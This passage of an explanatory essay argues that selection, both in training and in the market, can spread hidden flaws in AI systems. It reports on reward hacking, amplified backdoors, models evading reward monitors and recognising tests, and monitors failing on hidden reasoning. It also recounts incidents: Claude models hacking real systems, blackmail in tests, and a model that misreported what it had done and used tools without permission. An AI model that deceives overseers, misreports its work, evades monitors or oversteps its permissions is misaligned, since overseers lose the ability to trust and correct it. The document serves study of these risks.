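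This result assumes that some programs can come close to both maximums at once. If deception reduced a program's usefulness from 8 to 5, its total fitness would be 7 and the honest program would win. The result therefore depends largely on whether deceiving people makes a program less useful to them. The false "done" entries hardly reduce usefulness, since they occur only when a step has already failed. They would count towards *f*_d even if nothing in the office system aimed to deceive anyone, because the mathematics depends only on what wins resources.

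In Harris's model, people choose which AIs receive computing resources, much as breeders choose their animals, but selection still favours deception. The domestication reply therefore holds only if people can tell real usefulness from the appearance of it.

Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement, so that deceiving people would no longer help a program reproduce. He concedes that this would not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended. Software that counted the office system's "done" entries would miss false ones as easily as a manager who read them, so a test would have to check whether the employees had been paid.

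Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a great deal. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or adapt their design methods to what people and other AIs do. People do not respond to the AIs' behaviour either, so the model doesn't include customers who discover a flaw and stop using the system. Programs in the model also cannot merge or reuse parts of earlier systems, although developers already merge models on Hugging Face. The main theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, so they don't show whether a flaw would take over in 10 generations or 10,000.

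### Selection inside a training run

Selection can also act on habits within a single model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a program or person gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that during this training a language model's patterns of reasoning keep fairly stable success rates, while the model changes how often it uses each one. Some simple forms of reinforcement learning follow replicator dynamics exactly, with reward in place of fitness, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for language models. In the simplest version, if a habit earns 0.2 more reward than the alternative, each update can multiply its odds by *e*^0.2, or about 1.22. At that rate, the habit would grow from 1 per cent of attempts to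 half in 23 updates.

Training can favour hidden flaws for the same reason customers can. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026). Baum reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the incentives (*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, 2026). In an experiment by Zhang, a planted flaw at first appeared in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. Because it earned reward, it came to appear in between 40 and 98 per cent of cases on the kinds of input used in training (*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, 2026).

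In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to find out why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can address the cause. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. One is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will score well and does that.

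Varied training could favour reward-seeking over skills specific to one kind of task. If a developer spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 10 kinds of task, each specific skill has 1,000 attempts in which to develop. With 1,000 kinds, each specific skill has only 10, but reward-seeking can still earn reward in all 10,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

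Experiments on whether training makes models side more with their grader have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. A blogger tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect (vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The two models differ in many ways, including their starting points. In a toy model from the research group Geodesic, the starting point matters because habits that are already common get reinforced more often.

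Within a training run, the competitors are what Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, describes as computations inside one model that influence its actions. An automatic score can change their influence many times a day. Selection among finished systems is slower, usually taking months, and customers and developers must choose a whole model, accepting its flaws along with its strengths. Developers also choose among training recipes, a process that *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models separately.

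During training, a habit that occurs in only some attempts will usually become less common if it lowers the average reward. After training, a model's bad habit can spread even if it drives some customers away, as long as the model's other qualities attract more. But training and customer choice can both favour the same flaw if they rely on the same measure. For example, if a model learned to make false entries because it was rewarded for completed jobs, customers who compare completion rates will choose it.

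## How long a flaw can go unnoticed while copies multiply

A flaw that helps a system win customers keeps spreading until somebody finds it, so premise 4 depends on how long that takes. Detection has several stages and can stall at any of them.

### The stages of detection

In the office scenario, the flaw enters when the software firm fine-tunes the company's model. The first symptom is the first false "done" entry that anyone sees. Recognition comes when somebody realises that the system, not a clerk, is at fault. The detection lag ends when an engineer traces the false entries to the fine-tuning. Repair takes more time, because the firm must retrain the model, test it and persuade customers to install the new version.

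If the number of flawed systems doubles every 2 months (*d*), it grows 16-fold over a lag of 8 months (*L*), according to the formula 2^(*L*/*d*). The table starts with 100 flawed systems, divides the 8 months into stages and adds 2 months for repair.

| Stage | Length | Growth during the stage | Flawed systems at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to first symptom | 1 month | 1.4 times | 141 |
| First symptom to recognition | 3 months | 2.8 times | 400 |
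| Recognition to discovery of the cause | 4 months | 4 times | 1,600 |
| Repair | 2 months | 2 times | 3,200 |

Saving a month at any stage reduces the final number of copies by the same 29 per cent, though the stages need different remedies. Heavier use of a system makes the first symptom appear sooner but doesn't help an engineer find the cause. To find it, the engineer needs the training records, which the firm that altered the model has and its customers don't.

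Recognizing the flaw is enough to make customers stop installing copies, but a developer who wants to keep it out of a successor with new weights also has to know which data or reward to leave out.

The result depends only on the ratio of the lag *L* to the doubling time *d*. A lag of 8 weeks with a doubling every 2 weeks also gives 16 times as many systems. The doubling time depends on the *generation time*, the time from a system's release to the release of the systems built from it. If each system stays in use and leads to one new system per generation, the doubling time equals the generation time. If each leads to three, the number of systems quadruples each generation, so the doubling time is half the generation time.

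Exponential growth is often the wrong assumption because markets fill up. The formula gives 4,096 office systems after two years, but if only 1,000 firms could ever use one, the standard curve for growth with a ceiling gives about 804. Growth can also be steady instead of exponential, as it was for Qwen derivatives in 2026.

A closed model that a company runs on its own computers spreads differently. A new version can reach all its users on the day of release, so its reach doesn't keep doubling afterward. If the flaw does the same amount of damage every day, it does only twice as much damage when it goes unnoticed for eight months as when it goes unnoticed for four. The flaw can still multiply through successors, because the company may begin training several new models before it finds the cause.

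### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of a trait that spread before anyone noticed. It describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time, and the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

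OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and the company investigated again. This time it found that many of the goblins appeared in responses to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

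The instruction behind the personality asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its programming assistant, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

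OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Yet as training continued, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread and strengthen such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in its later practice answers.
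4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model uses the tic even more readily.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

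Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who liked the goblins. The tendency was therefore still in the weights.

Finding the cause took about four months after the first measurements, and longer if the habit began before GPT-5.1. That was enough time for the habit to enter a successor model.

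A hidden flaw would probably take longer to notice. Mentions of goblins are easy to recognise, and a computer can count them across millions of conversations. A false "done" entry looks exactly like a true one until somebody compares it with the payroll. OpenAI also had records of its own rewards and training data, which could help it trace the cause. A small firm that finds an odd habit in a variant of someone else's open model usually has neither, so it may recognise the problem but never learn what caused it.

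The lag might be much shorter for a flaw that is visible and harmful. OpenAI measured the increase in November and didn't treat it as urgent, so the four months partly reflect how little the goblins mattered. If GPT-5.1 had been insulting customers, OpenAI would hardly have waited until GPT-5.4 to investigate again, and it would have had a stronger reason to delay GPT-5.5.

The way the trait spread applies more generally than the time it took to find. A reward for one setting changed behaviour in others, and fine-tuning data then passed the habit to a model that never had that setting. A harmful trait could have spread the same way. The investigation also left OpenAI better prepared, because it produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and tracing problems to their source.

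### An error without a symptom

Users could at least see the goblins. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error that no user could have reported.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*. Developers can search this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive, but using it in training is risky. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intentions. Developers who want to continue using the traces to detect misbehaviour therefore try to keep them out of reward calculations.

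Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error gave the reward program access to the traces in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

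The error was in the training process, so each new model was exposed to it during training, whatever weights it started from. The error produced nothing that looked like a malfunction, so how long it went unnoticed depended entirely on when somebody checked the process.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimates in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that noticing the larger error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, for example by reading 100 random samples of what the reward program received. Anthropic had already discovered a separate error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, and Redwood thinks the company should have changed its procedures then.

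If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 99.98 per cent chance (1 − 0.92^100) of including at least one of them. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The check also works only if the person doing it knows that a visible reasoning trace is a mistake. Redwood suspects that many teams were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, but calls this speculation.

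In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also accidentally graded reasoning traces in some training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, two small models and the Instant series from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. The same mistake thus persisted through several releases at two rival companies.

The damage may have been slight. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning traces revealed less, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic is unsure how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

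Any effect could outlast the error, however. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. Anthropic notes that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model that learned to write less revealing reasoning could pass the habit on to its successors, whose other flaws would then take longer to find.

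### Why flaws escape tests

Companies test their models before release, which usually reveals flaws that appear often in ordinary use but may miss rare ones. If the office system makes a false entry in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing one. The developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance, and would still have to notice that the entry was false. If customers together gave the system a million tasks a day, it would make about 100 false entries a day, but each customer would receive only a few of them.

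Larger tests don't help if they all resemble the training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an AI trained on a computer game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Its developers rewarded it for collecting the coin, but it learned to run to the right. It would have scored perfectly on a million tests with the coin in its usual place, although a single test with the coin on the left could have exposed the mistake.

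Anthropic had a similar difficulty with complex work. It found the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview when its own staff used the model, not in its tests. When the company first let staff use the model, it didn't know how much risk the model posed. It had seen loosely similar cheating during training but couldn't tell how that would carry over to real work.

The company also tested a key part of the system that monitors its reinforcement learning. The monitor flagged about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count each as a severe problem. It didn't reliably catch the rest, including doing only the part of a task that the grader would check and stating a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. A false "done" entry closely resembles both.

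Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. No hack escaped a severe rating after a single attempt, but about 40 per cent did when Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds of revision and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

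#### Models that recognise a test

A flaw can also be common in use but rare in tests because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. o3 and newer models came to reason about the test situation more often during training meant to improve their abilities.

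Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Its testers will then see misbehaviour in only one of every 10,000 tests, so they will need ten times as many tests to find it as they would if the model recognised none. If the model recognises every test, no amount of testing will reveal the misbehaviour. This could happen just because the model has learned that certain kinds of request call for extra care, even if it isn't hiding a plan.

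Testers can look for signs of a flaw in a model's reasoning trace, but traces may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces reveal less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Acting unnoticed is a further skill, and measured success rates are still low. Anthropic reports that in one test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning traces rose from about 0 to 3.8 per cent with Mythos Preview.

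#### Records that nobody has read

Sometimes evidence of a flaw exists but nobody has looked at it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts.

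Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The review depends on Claude's ability to spot Claude's misbehaviour, and AI judges may share the errors of the models they judge. Even so, it shows how quickly a company can search its records once it has a reason to. The stored transcripts serve part of the purpose of the flight recorder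 that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers may keep no such records, and if it does, the model's original developer cannot see them.

In this case, the problem persisted after Anthropic recognised it. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents accompanying earlier models. Even a well-studied fault can take time to fix. Some Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, and Anthropic took several months to develop countermeasures.

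The timing of reviews also affects how long a flaw can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate document with each new model. Its leading public models have come out about every three months, so two may appear between risk reports. OpenAI moved faster in September 2026, when it launched three models and had another almost ready, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026).

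Anthropic now also publishes findings between its regular reports. The October report describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool. The cases found so far had very little effect on the outside world. Reporting such minor cases can reduce the time it takes to detect more serious flaws with the same cause.

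### A flaw caught before release

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI had almost ready, is the clearest recent evidence against premise 4. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October.

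Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two respects when tested. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The office system has almost exactly these faults. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, which is the office system's attraction too. Customers might well have chosen it for that reason, but OpenAI scrapped the release because of what its tests found.

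OpenAI recognised the problem before the number of outside users began to grow. An obvious harmful flaw in a leading company's model can evidently be found within one generation, and the company may give up a release because of it. Zeff calls such a decision rare for a major developer.

Comparing a model with its predecessor reveals where the new model is worse, so it works best for a flaw that has just entered a lineage. It works poorly for a flaw that has been there for several generations, because the comparison shows no change if both models have the flaw to the same degree. An absolute standard, such as a maximum rate of false reports, would also catch an old flaw if the developer had thought to measure it.

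A company can also cancel a release without finding what caused the flaw. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, but those may share much of GPT-6.1 Astra's training recipe, so the flaw could recur if the company can't identify what produced it. Many variants in a lineage come from small firms that fine-tune an open model, and these firms are unlikely to test as thoroughly as OpenAI.

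### Looking inside the model

If a model's words and actions don't reveal a flaw, its internal activity might. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent while it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the broader term *monitorability* for how well people can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

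Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. An *autoencoder* is a program that learns to convert its input into another form from which it can reconstruct the original. Here that form is readable text. Testers may read in it that the model suspects a test, even if the model's answer and reasoning trace don't mention this. Being able to reconstruct the internal activity from the text doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true, so investigators still need to confirm what they read by other means.

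According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in 2026. It had aimed to explain completely how a model works, which proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for reading internal activity, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move from full explanation to practical problems by December 2025.

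These tools could shorten several stages of the lag. A monitor that detects an intention to deceive can raise an alarm before any customer sees a false entry, and an investigator who can tell what prompted an action is more likely to find its cause. The tools need access to the model's weights or to the activity those weights produce. A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet must rely on the developer to run the tools, whereas anyone with enough skill and computing power can examine an open model.

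Faster detection may not be enough if development also speeds up. Suppose better tools cut the detection lag from 8 months to 4, while AI-assisted development cuts the doubling time from 2 months to 20 days. The number of flawed systems would then grow about 64-fold (2⁶) before anyone found the cause, compared with 16-fold (2⁴) under the original lag and doubling time. Proposed waiting periods between generations would help by lengthening the doubling time.

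## Whether similar systems fail together, and whether variety helps

If a flaw spreads before anyone finds it, the damage depends partly on whether the flawed systems fail at the same time. Systems have *correlated failures* if they fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would. A *monoculture* is a population of systems that share a design or a crucial component. Premise 5 is that many similar flawed systems do more harm than one, or harm that is harder to undo. This premise is mainly about monocultures.

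### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a hospital has five AI systems check every drug order, and a dangerous dose reaches a patient only if all five miss it. Each system misses 1 per cent of dangerous doses. If they fail independently, all five miss one dangerous dose in 10 billion (0.01^5). Now suppose a fifth of each system's failures have a cause that all five share, such as a mistake in a medical database they all learned from. All five then miss about one dangerous dose in 500 (a fifth of 1 per cent). Each system is as accurate as before, but a joint failure is about 20 million times as likely.

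Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula for *m* systems:

chance that all fail = *s* + (1 − *s*) *r*^*m*

Here *s* is the chance that the shared cause occurs and *r* is each system's chance of failing when it doesn't. In the hospital, *s* is 0.002 and *r* is about 0.008. Adding systems shrinks only the part of the formula that contains *r*. One system fails once in 100 cases, two fail together about once in 484, and five or fifty fail together about once in 500. The hospital therefore gains almost nothing by buying more than two.

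The correlation between any two of these systems' failures is only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A buyer can't conclude from that figure that the systems are varied enough, because Chen proves that for three or more systems, correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail.

For example, suppose systems A, B and C are each wrong half the time. In the first of two markets, four outcomes are equally likely: all three are wrong, only A is, only B is, or only C is. In the second, the four equally likely outcomes are that none is wrong, A and B are, A and C are, or B and C are. Any two systems look independent in both markets, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first market and never in the second.

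Chen also measured joint failure directly, using 67 language models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, which is about 2.5 times the rate that the correlations between pairs would suggest. Chen also gave 52 models a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same 10. If many models choose from a list, one of them will often be right by luck, but most work, including the office system's, doesn't come with a list of options.

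Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, only how they cluster. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a costly AI failure in any year. The average is 10 claims a year whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the insurer receives more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms run one model and a flaw makes them all fail at once, the insurer receives no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the remaining year. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied this kind of risk while working for insurance companies. In their experiments with small models, errors correlated most when the models shared an algorithm, training data or a base model.

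Premise 5 therefore holds when harm grows faster than the number of failures. This can happen when many failures at once use up an insurer's money or leave a town without a working hospital. If each failure does the same amount of harm regardless of how many others happen with it, a thousand failures on one day do no more harm than a thousand spread over a century.

### Copying weights and copying a recipe

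Real systems vary in how closely they are related. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this matters. A *jailbreak* is a request worded to get around a model's safety training.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 models that an earlier project had pretrained using 25 data recipes, each a different way of choosing and filtering the text. The three models for each recipe differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then gave every model the same 3,212 jailbreaks, collected 20 answers to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

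They then compared the models in pairs. The correlation is close to 1 if the requests that most often get past one model also most often get past the other. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for chance variation in the answers. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's weak points that the other's would predict.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Share predicted |
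|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 97% |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 66% |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 | 61% |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from repeating pretraining, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same starting weights and the same order of text. The correlation was still only 0.844, because tiny differences in how chips calculate add up over a long run.

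A developer who copies a model's weights copies nearly all of its weak points, while one who copies only the recipe gets a partly different set. Thousands of variants of one open model therefore come close to a monoculture, even if their developers work independently. A successor pretrained from scratch does not, because its weak points are partly different, which is also why it needs its own safety tests. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data the teacher generated, also mostly requires the two to share a base model.

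The recipe matters more for how *often* a model fails. It accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in the models' overall failure rates, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the order of the safety examples, though these shares are very uncertain. The recipe also directly causes some flaws, such as the false "done" entries that a carelessly designed reward encourages in every new run.

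Even the models with different data recipes shared much else, including their architecture and safety training, so 0.779 is not an estimate for models from rival companies. Some requests are also harder than others for any model to refuse, which makes all pairs look alike. When Chang and colleagues removed the effect of this difficulty in a subset of 1,212 requests, the gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs of one recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

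The study's main limit is that its largest models had 1 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, because repeating the pretraining of a large model is very expensive. For one recipe, the gap was 0.204 with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to show a trend, and larger models trained separately might share more weak points.

### Different companies, same mistakes

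There is some evidence that better models become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models in a dataset of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice predicts. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for models sharing a developer or architecture.

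A buyer can't always tell from the developers' names which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

When models make similar mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, including about 14 per cent on which the vote was wrong.

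These were tests of language models on exam questions. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined older, narrower systems that companies were already selling. For each of three tasks, it compared products from three vendors, using eleven datasets in all. The vendors included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three products got some of the same cases wrong. The table shows five of the datasets.

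| Task | Error rate of the best product | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (ExpW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Judging whether takeaway reviews are positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

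Someone whose voice one product can't understand can buy another, unless all three fail to understand it. Upgrades did little for people in that position. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon reduced its error rate on the takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points. Its product began to correctly read 78 reviews that all three vendors had misread, but it also began to misread 78 others that its two rivals already got wrong. Across all the upgrades in the study, only 10 per cent of the improvement was on cases that both rivals failed, though these made up 27 per cent of the cases with room for improvement.

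Products may fail on the same cases simply because those cases are hard. Toups and colleagues found that products failed together more often on faces whose expressions people disagreed about. But all three products also failed on some faces that people found easy. Shared data or components might explain those failures, but the researchers couldn't check because the vendors disclose so little about their products.

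People also make correlated mistakes. When two dermatologists and two AI models classified the same images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. So replacing varied AI systems with people who all had the same training might not reduce the number of patients whom everyone misdiagnoses.

Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen interviewees at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75^20) of applicants would have received no interview. With language models, about 20 per cent received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but any who were suitable had no other firm to turn to.

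### When one AI checks another

AI developers often use one model to grade another's answers, filter its training data or watch for misbehaviour. If both models make the same mistake, the checker approves it, and developers cannot tell from the agreement alone that the answer is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. If two checkers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

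*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false reports that a task is done. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false report 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3 per cent, but halving one checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9 per cent.

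Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models. By one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different model families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet false agreement was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8, and by another method it was slightly higher. A developer who replaces an accurate checker with a less accurate one from another company could easily end up worse off.

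An auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues show two checkers a pair of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. Suppose both checkers accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The auditor can identify those 6 errors but not the other 4, where the checkers accept only the false claim and so appear to be right.

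Adding more AI judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

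effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

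Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, and a panel with only the best judge from each family was worth even fewer votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing before they answered made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent. However, the task was unusually difficult. Each judge got about a third of the items wrong, and the human annotators had also disagreed on many of the items.

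AI judges can also distort comparisons between models. When a judge's own answer is wrong, it marks other models correct for giving the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who relied on such a judge might release a variant that had inherited the judge's flaw. Premise 4 is therefore stronger where the systems used to find flaws belong to the same lineage as the systems that have them.

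### The 1970 corn blight

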